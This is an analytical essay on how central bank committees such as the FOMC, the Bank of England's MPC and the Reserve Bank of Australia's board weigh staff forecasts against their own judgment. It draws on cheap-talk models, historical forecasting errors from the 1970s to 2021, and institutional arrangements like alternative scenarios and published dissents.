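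The model fits the FOMC less well in other respects. Its uninformed principal cannot tell one project from another, whereas FOMC members follow the economy closely and question the staff about their assumptions. The staff also do not openly propose a favorite interest rate. Members rely on the staff less obviously, in that much of what they know about the outlook comes from staff documents.

Real authority is also difficult to measure. One could count how often a principal overrules her agent, but Aghion and Tirole warn that an agent may not propose something he expects her to reject. The Fed's staff sometimes write the policy options around what they expect the Committee to want, so few rejections could mean either that the staff control the decision or that the Committee does.

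A committee may also choose not to overrule its staff. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, so that they keep making an effort on the rest. Committee members who let small disagreements with the staff pass but acted on large ones would be doing much the same, and their decisions would still usually follow the staff's documents.

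Overruling a central bank's staff may make them work less hard, as the theory predicts, but researchers cannot tell from the Fed's record whether it does, because they can observe the forecasts but not the effort behind them.

### Advice from an interested expert

A committee can use its staff's proposals even if the staff have different interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, ask how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a different decision. In their model, the expert knows something relevant, called the state, and sends the decision-maker a message. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both.

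An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses the example of interest rates. The state *t* is how close the economy is to a recession, and the action is how much to cut rates. In the standard version, *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The committee wants a cut of exactly *t*, and the adviser wants a cut of *t* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual cut and the cut it wants. The committee knows *b* but cannot verify what the adviser tells it.

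Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the committee believed exact reports, an adviser who saw a state of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the cut he wanted. A committee that expected this would subtract 0.1, so he would report 0.7. Each adjustment would prompt another, so exact reports are not credible.

A vaguer report can be credible, because the adviser can then exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose he reports only whether the state is below or above some cut-off *c*. After hearing "below", the committee chooses the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. After hearing "above", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For the adviser to report honestly, he must be indifferent between the two actions when the state is exactly *c*. His ideal action there, *c* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between them:

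*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the committee's two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. At a state of 0.3 the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. At 0.2 he wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully reports "below 0.3". He would like a slightly larger cut than he gets, but exaggerating would bring a much larger one.

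More messages would require a smaller bias. The same indifference condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it, so with three messages, the second and third ranges are 4*b* and 8*b* longer than the lowest. Since all three must fit between 0 and 1, 12*b* must be less than 1, which means *b* must be below about 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, at most two messages can be credible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off for two messages falls to zero, and the committee can learn nothing from the adviser.

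In general, staff can send only a limited number of credible messages, and their advice can be more informative when their preferences are closer to the committee's. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem. Staff advice may convey less than these limits allow, because even a useful message conveys nothing if the committee expects it to be meaningless.

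### Should the committee let the adviser decide?

In this model, the committee can do better by giving up its vote. An adviser who makes the decision always misses the committee's ideal by exactly *b*, but he uses everything he knows. The table compares the typical miss, measured as the root mean squared error, when the committee decides after hearing the most informative credible advice and when the adviser decides:

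| Adviser's bias *b* | Most messages that are credible | Typical miss if the committee decides | Typical miss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | No informative advice | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | No informative advice | 0.29 | 0.30 |

With a bias of 0.1, the committee loses more in information by keeping the decision than it gains in control. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

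But the choice depends on the bias, and a real committee may not know whether *b* is 0.05 or 0.3, in which case it cannot tell whether delegating would help. The result also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no choices and finds that advice to an uninformed principal can lead to the same outcome as delegation. In that setting, a more biased agent gets more bad projects accepted.

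The adviser can also get the decision he wants when the committee keeps the vote. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed party honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other party accepts the conclusions, and the outcome is the same whichever party has formal authority. A committee that received only a finished forecast would be in a similar position, but the documents FOMC participants receive from the staff also explain many of the assumptions.

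### Do the Fed's staff want something different?

If committee members thought the staff strongly preferred higher or lower rates, they should treat its precise forecasts as little more than vague hints. In practice, members' own forecasts have stayed very close to the staff's. This suggests that members saw little conflict of interest, although they could have been wrong.

Staff who wanted higher interest rates would have reason to overstate inflation and growth and to understate unemployment. The staff did tend to overstate inflation, but in Romer and Romer's data they also overstated unemployment by 0.15 percentage points on average and understated growth by 0.22 points, which would tend to favor lower rates. Only the inflation error is clearly larger than chance would explain. The staff look somewhat pessimistic, with no consistent slant toward higher or lower rates, but an average over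 more than twenty years could hide slants that changed direction.

The staff also have less freedom to mislead than the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes costless, unverifiable talk from disclosure in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. Staff forecasts fall between the two. Members can question the assumptions at the meeting and later compare the numbers with what happened, and outsiders can make the same comparison after five years. But members may find it much harder to notice a risk that the staff left out.

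Honest advice can still suffer from a conflict of interest. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies an adviser who must spend resources to gather information. The adviser gathers less information rather than hiding what they learn. A committee with such an adviser could find no sign of concealment and still lack information it needed.

The Fed's staff may also want to please the chair, or to avoid writing options that the Committee will reject. If they adjust their work to what senior members already believe, the Committee may mistake its own opinion for independent confirmation. A model of an adviser with a fixed preference for higher rates does not capture this problem.

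### When to defer and when to check

If the staff know more and want the same outcome, members should follow them on questions of fact, even if this makes members look passive. Members would still need to decide how to weigh inflation against unemployment. The case for following the staff's inflation forecast is strongest for 1979 to 2001, when members' departures from it did not improve accuracy.

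When an adviser's interests differ from the committee's, the committee should respond differently, even if the adviser is just as knowledgeable. The simplest response is to discount the advice. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the committee chooses 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3", although the adviser would on average prefer 0.75. Discounting removes the slant but doesn't recover the lost detail, since the committee still cannot tell a state of 0.4 from one of 0.9.

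To recover that detail, the committee needs some way to check, such as investigating for itself or consulting other advisers. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that consulting several experts helps when their biases are small and opposite, though even then they will not reveal everything.

Checking takes effort and, judging by Aghion and Tirole's model, may do more harm than good when the committee and its adviser already have similar interests. How much a committee should check therefore depends mainly on how far its adviser's interests differ from its own, and less on how much more the adviser knows. *Advice and Competence* (2025) also describes common circumstances in which an adviser's competence is in tension with the quality of the advice. Central bank economists have no obvious stake in a particular interest rate, whereas an AI laboratory that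 wants to release a model benefits if its overseers think the model is safe.

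## When have staff and committee been wrong, together or apart?

Fed staff and policymakers have shared most of the Fed's largest errors. In the 1970s, both officials and outside economists overestimated how much the economy could produce. In 2008 and 2021, committee members and staff mostly misread the economy in the same direction, although the staff's 2021 numbers are still secret. The best-known exception is 1996, when Alan Greenspan correctly doubted the productivity figures behind the staff's inflation forecast. Even then, members who believed the staff forecast could support his decision to leave interest rates unchanged.

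### The output gap in the 1970s

Potential output is the most the economy can sustain. An output gap of −5 means that output is 5 percent below potential, which normally implies spare capacity and little pressure on prices. Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it, and in the 1970s their estimates were much too high.

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, compared the gaps that the government published at the time with estimates based on data from 1999. He used figures from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, not the Fed staff's own. The official figures overstated spare capacity by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975. Several overlapping mistakes contributed:

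- Officials assumed in 1970 that potential output would grow 4.3 percent a year, close to the 4.2 percent average growth of the previous two decades. Growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged only 2.8 percent, and officials did not lower their estimate to 3 percent until 1979.
- They thought unemployment could fall to 4 percent without pushing up inflation. A later official estimate for the same period is about 6 percent. By the rule of thumb then in use, each point of unemployment was worth 3 points of output, so this mistake alone could put the gap off by 6 points.
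- Early figures for actual output were too low after recessions, which may explain as much as 5 points of the error in 1975.

To find out what this did to interest rates, Orphanides used the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + *π* + ½(*π* − 2) + ½*y*

Here *π* is inflation and *y* is the output gap. With inflation at 6 percent and no gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 10 percent. If officials believe that output is 10 percent below potential, it gives 5 percent. For the 1970s, the rule gives rates surprisingly close to the Fed's when it uses the data available at the time, but consistently higher rates when it uses later data.

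The output gap figured in the FOMC's decision at its August 1970 meeting. The staff forecast a modest recovery from that year's recession. One governor noted that, on the staff's projections, output would still be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential in the second quarter of 1971, which he thought unsatisfactory. Other members wanted to concentrate on inflation, which was still above 4 percent. Late in the meeting the Committee split six to six over whether to ease policy further, with the chair in favor, but it finally voted to ease, with three members dissenting.

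The projected gap was quite accurate when judged against the official estimates of potential output, but those estimates were mistaken. Scoring only the staff's growth forecasts would therefore have revealed little wrong with the advice at this meeting.

### How much of the inflation did the error cause?

A lasting error in estimating the output gap can produce lasting inflation. Suppose output is at its potential but officials believe it is 6 percent below. Under the Taylor rule, inflation stabilizes only when the interest rate reaches its neutral level, 2 + *π*. That requires ½(*π* − 2) − 3 = 0, so inflation settles at 8 percent, even though officials are aiming for 2 percent.

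This calculation shows that the error was large enough to matter, but not that the Committee reasoned as the rule implies. In 1976 the Fed kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule gave with official data. An output gap 4 points smaller would explain the difference, and in January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by that amount. Policymakers may have expected the correction, which would mean they did not always believe the official numbers.

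Political pressure is a rival explanation. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) cites research on the White House tapes documenting that President Nixon persistently pressed Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chair, to adopt policies contrary to Burns's own writings. Under that pressure, Burns might have kept rates low even with a correct estimate of the gap.

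Burns later named slower productivity growth and a higher natural rate of unemployment as two major causes of the inflation. Herbert Stein, who served on Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and later chaired it, called the belief in 4 percent unemployment its "most serious error". Both accounts support Orphanides, though a former official would also find it easier to admit a technical mistake than to admit giving in to a president.

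Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, reexamined the question using research on full employment that economists had published during the 1970s. They point out that if the Taylor rule describes the policies of the 1970s, it is hard to recommend as a guide to good policy. That may be why the dispute has lasted. The errors in the official figures are well documented, but how much they contributed to the inflation is not settled.

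Consulting more experts would probably not have helped the Committee much in the early 1970s. Orphanides quotes the economist Peter Clark, who wrote in 1979 that researchers had disagreed very little about potential output from 1964 to 1974. The most useful warning was inflation, which accelerated in 1973 while official figures still showed plenty of spare capacity.

Estimates of the output gap have remained unreliable. According to *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, later revisions are typically about as large as the estimated gap. Most of the error comes from having to estimate the current trend without data from later years, and revisions to economic data are a smaller problem. Orphanides and van Norden also found that inflation forecasts using real-time estimates of the gap were often less accurate than forecasts that ignored it.

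### Greenspan and the productivity figures

In the 1990s, economists made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast the economy's capacity was growing, because productivity, or output per hour of work, had accelerated. In 1995, the Council of Economic Advisers projected that productivity would grow 1.2 percent a year until 2002. By 2001, it had raised its estimate of the trend to 2.3 percent.

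This matters for inflation because productivity growth offsets pay increases. If pay rises 3.5 percent and productivity rises 1 percent, the labor cost per unit of output rises about 2.5 percent. If productivity instead rises 2.5 percent, that cost rises only about 1 percent, and firms have less reason to raise prices.

Greenspan thought the official figures left out much of the improvement in productivity. Companies told him computers were changing how they worked, and rising profits were hard to reconcile with weak productivity. The figures also implied that productivity in services had not improved in twenty years. In 1996 he asked the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman to break the data down by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people considered plausible.

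The likely cause was faulty price data. Statisticians know fairly well what a business earns, but they need a price index to work out how much it produced. If a firm's revenue and its measured prices both rise 5 percent, its output appears not to have grown. But if its prices really rose only 3 percent, output grew about 2 percent, and the official data understated productivity and overstated inflation.

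Greenspan had another reason to be skeptical. Kliesen found that the Greenbook had modestly but systematically overpredicted consumer price inflation during the Fed's rate increases of 1994–95.

The staff were not persuaded by Greenspan's views on inflation and productivity. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Board in June 1996, recalls wondering whether the Greenbook was really the chair's forecast, in an extract from his book that the Minneapolis Fed published. At Meyer's first meeting, Greenspan disagreed with the Greenbook about both inflation and productivity, which convinced Meyer that the forecast was the staff's.

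### Did Greenspan overrule the staff?

Pressure to raise rates was strong by September 1996. The Mail & Guardian reported that most regional Fed presidents doubted that the economy had changed much, and it called a rate increase "virtually certain". The staff expected growth to be at or slightly above its sustainable pace and inflation to stay somewhat above that of recent years, because labor was scarce and pay was rising faster.

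The Committee voted 11 to 1 to leave its rate unchanged. But the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) show that most members thought inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, and they kept a formal bias toward raising rates before the next meeting. They could wait because growth was slowing and any rise in inflation would probably be small and gradual. A few were close to voting for an increase. Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented because he thought long periods of scarce labor had usually led to higher inflation.

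By the November meeting, the staff had moved slightly toward the optimists. They had lowered their estimate of the NAIRU, the lowest unemployment rate that does not cause inflation to accelerate, to 5.6 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), Governor Janet Yellen welcomed the change as a sensible response to two years of evidence. She still agreed with the staff that inflation would eventually accelerate if unemployment stayed at about 5.2 percent. Meyer also considered the staff's forecast more likely than a gentler outcome, but he thought there was time to wait.

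Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, went further than either of them and called that year's productivity numbers "just not believable". Anderson and Kliesen say that Greenspan convinced the Committee almost single-handedly. He was certainly the main advocate, but Jordan's remark and a similar complaint by Governor Wayne Angell in 1993 suggest that he was not alone.

In 1996 Greenspan openly disagreed with the staff, but the decision did not require the Committee to reject their forecast. It even raised the rate by a quarter point in March 1997. The Committee more clearly overruled the staff in early 1999. By then the staff had repeatedly predicted a rise in inflation that did not come. According to Anderson and Kliesen, Greenspan asked members to accept his projections instead of the staff's and persuaded them to delay a rate increase.

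Events mostly supported Greenspan. Consumer prices rose only 1.7 percent in 1997, after 3.3 percent in 1996, even though unemployment fell below 5 percent. Later revisions brought the official productivity data closer to what companies had been telling him. Private forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were no quicker than the staff, and did not raise their estimate of long-run productivity growth until 2000.

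But Greenspan had also raised the idea early, asking David Stockton, a senior member of the staff, in August 1992 whether trend productivity growth might exceed 1 percent. Stockton said he would not bet on it, because productivity usually jumps early in a recovery and people had mistaken such a jump for a new trend in the 1980s. Economists now usually date the acceleration to about 1995, so Stockton's caution was reasonable at the time.

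It was also unclear what faster productivity growth should mean for interest rates. Don Kohn, then the Fed's director of monetary affairs, presented a staff simulation in which productivity growth rose by a percentage point for ten years. This held down inflation only temporarily. Companies invested more and households spent more because they expected higher incomes, while the economy's capacity grew gradually, so interest rates eventually had to rise. Greenspan adopted a similar argument in 1998, saying that productivity was raising share prices and, through them, spending.

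### The recession of 2007–09

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the staff's and the Committee's forecasts were both far too optimistic. In December 2007, the staff expected slow growth but no recession. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, later decided that one had begun that month. In January 2008, most FOMC participants projected that unemployment would be between 5.0 and 5.3 percent at the end of 2009, but it was about 10 percent.

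By the April 2008 meeting, according to its minutes, the staff expected output to fall in the first half of the year and recover modestly in the second, partly because of tax rebates. Instead, output collapsed in the second half.

The Committee's decisions were better than these forecasts. Between September 2007 and April 2008, it cut its rate from 5.25 to 2 percent, a very large cut given that its members did not expect the economy to shrink much. They were partly insuring against risks that their most likely forecasts left out. But on September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Committee left the rate at 2 percent. It did not cut it again until three weeks later, between scheduled meetings.

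The staff did write alternative scenarios, some of them severe, but a warning that something could happen gives little help in judging how likely it is.

### Inflation in 2021–23

In December 2020, the staff forecast core inflation of 1.9 percent in 2023, which proved too low. This was partly because their convention was to assume no further stimulus, but Congress passed about $900 billion that month and another $1.9 trillion in March 2021.

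According to Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, core inflation was 1.4 percent in December 2020, reached 3.5 percent by the middle of 2021 and kept climbing. The FOMC's median projections followed it up with a lag:

| Projection made in | Core inflation at the end of 2021 | Core inflation at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
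| September 2021 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| December 2021 | 4.4% | 2.7% |

The projections for 2022 mattered more, because interest rates could still affect that year's inflation. Participants kept raising their forecast for 2021 while assuming that most of the excess inflation would soon disappear. Core inflation at the end of 2022 was close to 5 percent. In 2023, by contrast, inflation fell faster than the median participant had projected.

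Money and Banking describes these errors as serially correlated, meaning that a miss tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Some of this is unavoidable, since four projections of the same year's inflation will all be too low if one large surprise pushes it up. The repeated upward revisions are stronger evidence of a problem. Forecasters who make full use of new information should be about as likely to revise down as up, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they adjusted too little each time, though three revisions could still be bad luck.

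The Committee did not raise its rate until March 2022, when core inflation was the highest in forty years. Poor forecasts explain only part of the delay. In August 2020 the Fed had adopted a policy of letting inflation run moderately above 2 percent to make up for earlier shortfalls, so some delay was intentional. *Money and Banking* also argues that the Committee tolerated high inflation for longer than it would have tolerated a comparable loss of jobs. If so, a member with a perfect forecast might still have voted to wait.

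The staff's 2021 forecasts should come out in January 2027. Until then, it is hard to judge the staff's part in this, including whether they saw the danger earlier or later than members did. The minutes show that the staff expected that year's rise in inflation to be transitory as late as the autumn, but they do not give the full forecast or show how seriously the staff took the chance that inflation would last. In the decade before 2018, the median member usually forecast slightly more inflation than the staff did, so the projections in the table may not match the staff's numbers.

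### What averages and famous cases leave out

Average accuracy can hide how a forecaster performs when the economy changes. Suppose one forecaster misses inflation by 0.5 points in nine years out of ten and by 3 points in the tenth. Another misses by 0.7 points in the nine ordinary years and by 2 points in the tenth. Over the decade, the second forecaster has the smaller root mean squared error, 0.92 points against 1.06. A researcher with data for only the nine ordinary years will conclude that the first forecaster is better.

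Studies of the staff's record in the calm 1990s have a similar problem. A committee that relies on one forecast also makes the same errors, and it learns about the largest ones when it has the least time to correct them. A second forecaster helps only by making different mistakes. In the early 1970s nearly everyone overestimated potential output, so another estimate would have made the Committee more confident without making it more accurate. Greenspan's evidence in the 1990s was more useful because much of it came from outside the official totals that other forecasters relied on.

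Famous cases also mislead because people remember them for their outcomes. Greenspan's doubts are famous because he was right. After the financial crisis, Kevin Warsh also disagreed with his colleagues about the economy's capacity, but his worries about inflation proved wrong for most of the next decade. A history of the Fed that includes only Greenspan's case makes overruling the staff look wiser than it usually is.

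A fairer test would cover every meeting at which members disagreed with the staff, whatever the outcome. Romer and Romer's comparison of the two sets of forecasts comes close, and it includes the years of the productivity debate. Between 1992 and 2001, the Committee's departures from the staff's growth forecasts helped predict growth, which fits the view that members recognized the economy's new strength before the staff did. Its departures from the staff's inflation forecasts still added no detectable information, even though Greenspan and the staff had argued mainly about inflation.

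## What arrangements give committee members a view of their own?

Central banks have tried to give committee members a view of their own by paying for separate economists, recruiting outsiders, writing alternative scenarios and publishing who disagreed. The evidence is strongest for separate economists. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks have their own research staffs, and their forecasts have contained useful information that the Board staff's lacked. They also dissent much more often than the governors in Washington. But there is little evidence that any of these arrangements changes interest rates, partly because a member who persuades colleagues before the vote has no need to dissent, so the voting record doesn't show that influence.

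### The Reserve Banks' own economists

Economists at each of the twelve Reserve Banks brief their president before FOMC meetings, which gives the president a second analysis of the national data to compare with the one from the Board of Governors' staff. Presidents also depend less on the chair than the Board's staff do, because each Bank's directors choose its president, subject to the Board's approval. The drawback is that the twelve research departments partly duplicate each other's work.

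The money spent on the presidents' research departments seems to produce some useful information, since Ellis and Liu found that the presidents' forecasts added information to the staff's. But the governors' forecasts did too, and the governors have no separate research departments, so a second staff can't be the only source of useful disagreement.

No Federal Reserve governor voted against an FOMC decision between 2005 and September 2024, while Reserve Bank presidents did so dozens of times. Having their own economists probably makes it easier for presidents to defend a minority position. Another possible reason for the difference is that governors work in the same building as the chair and may settle their disagreements before the meeting.

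Presidents' dissents also reflect conditions in their own districts. Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate found in *Regional Dissent* that when a district's unemployment rate was one percentage point above the national rate, its president was about nine percentage points more likely to dissent in favor of looser policy. This effect is large because most votes are not dissents.

It is less clear whether this is good. A weak district might be an early sign of trouble for the whole country, and the president's vote would then give colleagues information they need. Or the president might simply want lower rates for the district, even though the Committee must set one rate for everybody. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to check whether district conditions help predict the national economy after accounting for the staff forecast.

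### Economists for outsiders at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members. Five are Bank officials, and the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Committee* page, the external members are there to bring in outside thinking and expertise.

In the committee's first years, these external members had no staff of their own. Lucas (1999), in *The bankers are fighting like cats*, describes distinguished academics doing their own basic computer analysis because the Bank's economists reported to Mervyn King, the deputy governor. The external members could ask for research, but their requests had to pass through several layers of the Bank, and the results often came too late to inform the decision. King and other officials thought the external members were interfering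 with how the Bank managed its staff.

In October 1999, newspapers reported a dispute over research staff for the external members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). The external members had asked for a team of up to 20 economists to share, according to The Irish Times' *MPs upset at central bank row*, and got two each. The Independent's *Bank of England strikes deal to end MPC resources row* reports that the MPC would also hold six meetings a year to set research priorities, including one before each quarterly forecast. The meetings may have helped the external members more than the eight economists did, by giving them a say in what the much larger central staff worked on.

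A column in The Independent questioned whether the external members needed more help. It argued that they were originally meant to be non-executives, and that it was unclear why some needed five days a week for work that Charles Goodhart, another external member, did in two. Lucas reported a different worry, that ambitious Bank economists would avoid working for external members for fear of harming their careers. In that case, external members would not get the best staff.

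Being an external member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) is now officially a part-time job. HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024) set the commitment at about three days a week and the pay at £163,700 a year, and listed independence of thought among the requirements. A Bank of England job advertisement mentions an MPC Unit that supports the external members, who also receive the same staff briefings as the rest of the committee.

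Swati Dhingra, who joined the committee in 2022, shows how an external member can pursue her own line of research. In a questionnaire published by the Bank of England (2025), she recalled telling Parliament at her appointment hearing that it would be crucial to understand how higher energy costs spread through firms' supply chains. She made this the subject of her first two speeches on the committee. She had chosen the question before seeing how the Bank's staff would approach it, which is difficult for a member who starts from the staff's forecast.

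### Do the outsiders vote differently?

Spencer (2006), in *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members*, found significant differences between the dissents of internal and external members. This doesn't show that personal economists caused them, because the Chancellor picks external members partly for their independence, and they might dissent more even without staff. Comparing votes before and after the 1999 settlement would help, but the committee was only two and a half years old then, so there are few earlier votes.

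Having economists didn't guarantee frequent dissent either. The New Statesman reported a count by Kristin Forbes, a former external member, in which only 3 percent of votes from 2014 onward were dissents and no internal member had dissented since 2013. Forbes did not think anything improper was happening. Her count covers only a few years, and two internal members, the deputy governors Jon Cunliffe and Dave Ramsden, dissented in November 2017 by voting against a rate increase.

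Tony Yates, a former head of monetary policy strategy at the Bank, thinks the committee needs more outsiders because the insiders tend to vote together. The committee has five internal members and four external ones, so however good the external members' own research is, their votes can decide the outcome only when the insiders split.

### Australia's part-time board

In Australia the outsiders were a majority but still found it hard to challenge the officials. Until 2025, the board that set interest rates had six part-time outside members, many of them from business, alongside the governor, the deputy governor and the head of the Treasury department. *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), the report of a government-appointed panel, concluded that the outside members lacked the time, the access to staff and in many cases the expertise in monetary policy to test the governor's recommendation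 properly.

The panel wanted a specialist board whose external members would spend about a day a week on the job, meet the staff more often and see a wider range of policy options. It also wanted eight longer meetings a year instead of eleven short ones.

The new Monetary Policy Board took over in March 2025 with the same balance of three officials and six outsiders. It meets eight times a year, usually over two days, and publishes the vote count but not how each member voted. In July 2025 it surprised financial markets by leaving its rate at 3.85 percent, on a vote of six to three. Governor Michele Bullock said the disagreement was about timing, and the board cut the rate unanimously in August.

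The July split may mean that members have become more willing to disagree, but the old board did not publish its votes, so there is nothing to compare it with. The votes are also anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether the three dissenters were outsiders. Australia's external members are expected to give a day a week, much less than the three days the Bank of England expects, and they will probably still depend on the staff for most of what they know.

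### What alternative scenarios offer a member

A member who doubts the staff's baseline forecast may not need economists of her own if the staff have already worked out what her view would imply. Since the late 1990s, the Fed's staff have regularly shown the FOMC several alternative scenarios, which are forecasts that assume, for example, a housing slump or faster productivity growth.

Alternative scenarios take much less work than the baseline forecast. According to *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, a large team works on the baseline, whereas the staff usually build a scenario with one model and some judgment, and explain it more briefly. In the first two decades of this century, a typical forecast document had six or seven scenarios.

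The scenarios usually covered a good range. Growth and inflation can each be higher or lower than in the baseline, which gives four combinations. Of the documents since 2000, 88 percent had scenarios for at least three of them. The scenarios also became more realistic. In August 1995, the staff moved the natural rate of unemployment, or NAIRU, up or down by half a point and assumed that policymakers knew its true value. By January 2016, the policymakers in such a scenario discovered the change only gradually and kept making mistakes in the meantime, much as real policymakers had in the 1970s.

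Members have to judge for themselves how likely each scenario is, because the staff don't attach probabilities to them, as Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent in the baseline and 7 percent in a recession scenario. A member who puts the chance of recession at 10 percent expects unemployment of 4.3 percent, and one who puts it at 40 percent expects 5.2 percent. The two could have good reason to vote differently even if both accept all the staff's numbers.

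Acting on a scenario that does not happen has a downside. Garga and colleagues, whose paper was background for the Fed's 2025 review of its strategy, simulated a policymaker who at first thinks a recession is likely and keeps interest rates lower as a precaution. When the recession does not happen, the policymaker eventually has to raise rates above the path that would have been best without the precaution.

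Members may overlook that the staff also choose how the interest rate responds in each scenario. In most scenarios it follows the same simple formula as in the baseline, though the staff usually adjust the formula for recessions. The Committee might respond quite differently, so a member who wants to know what a different policy would achieve may have to ask for another simulation.

### How the scenarios fared

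The 2026 study of the Fed's scenarios compared them with actual growth and core inflation over the following year. From 2000 to the start of the pandemic, the baseline was closest to the outcome only 16 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for a random pick from the six or seven scenarios usually available.

A baseline forecast can be the best available even if it is almost never the closest to the outcome. Suppose one scenario puts growth a point above the baseline, another puts it a point below, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The baseline is never the closest, but its squared error is always 1. Each scenario is exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 points the other half, so its mean squared error is 2. A member who has to choose one forecast in advance should therefore choose the baseline.

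The study lists the single most accurate forecast from each year, so its impressive examples overstate the staff's accuracy. Among these, the "Housing Slump" scenario was nearly exact in June 2006, and a February 2000 scenario anticipated the fall in share prices. A scenario can also be accurate for the wrong reason. One called "Recession" came closest in March 2018, although no recession began until 2020. The similar scenario that September had the same growth as the baseline until 2021, so a recession scenario could be accurate long before the date it gave for the recession.

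In crises the scenarios tended to get the direction right but not the size. Between 2006 and 2009, those about financial trouble were consistently more accurate than the baseline. But *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025), another background paper for the Fed's review, found that none of the scenarios from 2007–08 was severe enough to match the financial crisis. None from 2019 predicted the pandemic. The October 2019 recession scenario came close to the following year's figures, but only by coincidence, since the pandemic caused the recession and the staff had assumed other causes.

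From 2007 to 2019, the range of scenarios covered the actual outcome most of the time. But a member who took every scenario seriously would also have worried about dangers that never materialized, such as severe financial stress from Europe in late 2012 and a loss of confidence in low inflation in 2014.

Nobody has measured whether the scenarios change the FOMC's decisions. When a reporter asked about tariffs in December 2024, Jerome Powell, then the chair, referred to scenarios the staff had prepared years earlier, and he later called scenarios "one of the best things" the staff do. This suggests the scenarios helped him think through an unfamiliar problem, but not that they changed his vote.

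Scenarios give members more independence when members choose the questions. At the Federal Reserve's *Second Thomas Laubach Research Conference* (2025), Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank's staff chose the first scenarios they published that year by listening to what MPC members said they were unsure about. One concern was productivity. The baseline assumed it would recover to its pre-pandemic level, so the staff worked out what would happen if it didn't.

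### Publishing disagreement

A member with a different view still has to be willing to express it. Central banks differ a great deal in how much of the disagreement they make public:

| Central bank | Who decides | What the public learns about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Up to 12 voters | Named votes; transcripts after about five years |
| Bank of England | 5 insiders, 4 outsiders | Named votes with the decision; transcripts of the policy discussion and vote after eight years |
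| Sweden's Riksbank | 5 insiders | Members can dissent publicly; a record of the discussion after five days |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | 3 officials, 6 outsiders | The number of votes on each side, without names |
| European Central Bank | 26-member Governing Council | Mostly consensus decisions; an account of the debate but no breakdown of votes |

A named vote gives members a reason to work out a position they can defend. Lombardelli said MPC members explain their votes in speeches and the minutes, and that some make up their minds surprisingly late, after hearing their colleagues. An external member argued in the Bank of England's *Independence and responsibility* that members must give their own assessment of the economy and should not limit themselves to a single committee view.

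But publishing the discussion can make members less willing to disagree. Until October 1993, most FOMC members did not know that the staff kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then disclosed the transcripts and agreed to publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares what members said before and after the change, and finds that they became less likely to voice disagreement with Alan Greenspan's policy proposals.

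Much of this would not have shown up in formal votes, because they were public all along and many members who object in discussion still vote with the chair. The study's main weakness is that everyone learned about the transcripts at the same time. Greenspan's reputation was also growing in those years, and that might have discouraged objections even if the transcripts had stayed secret.

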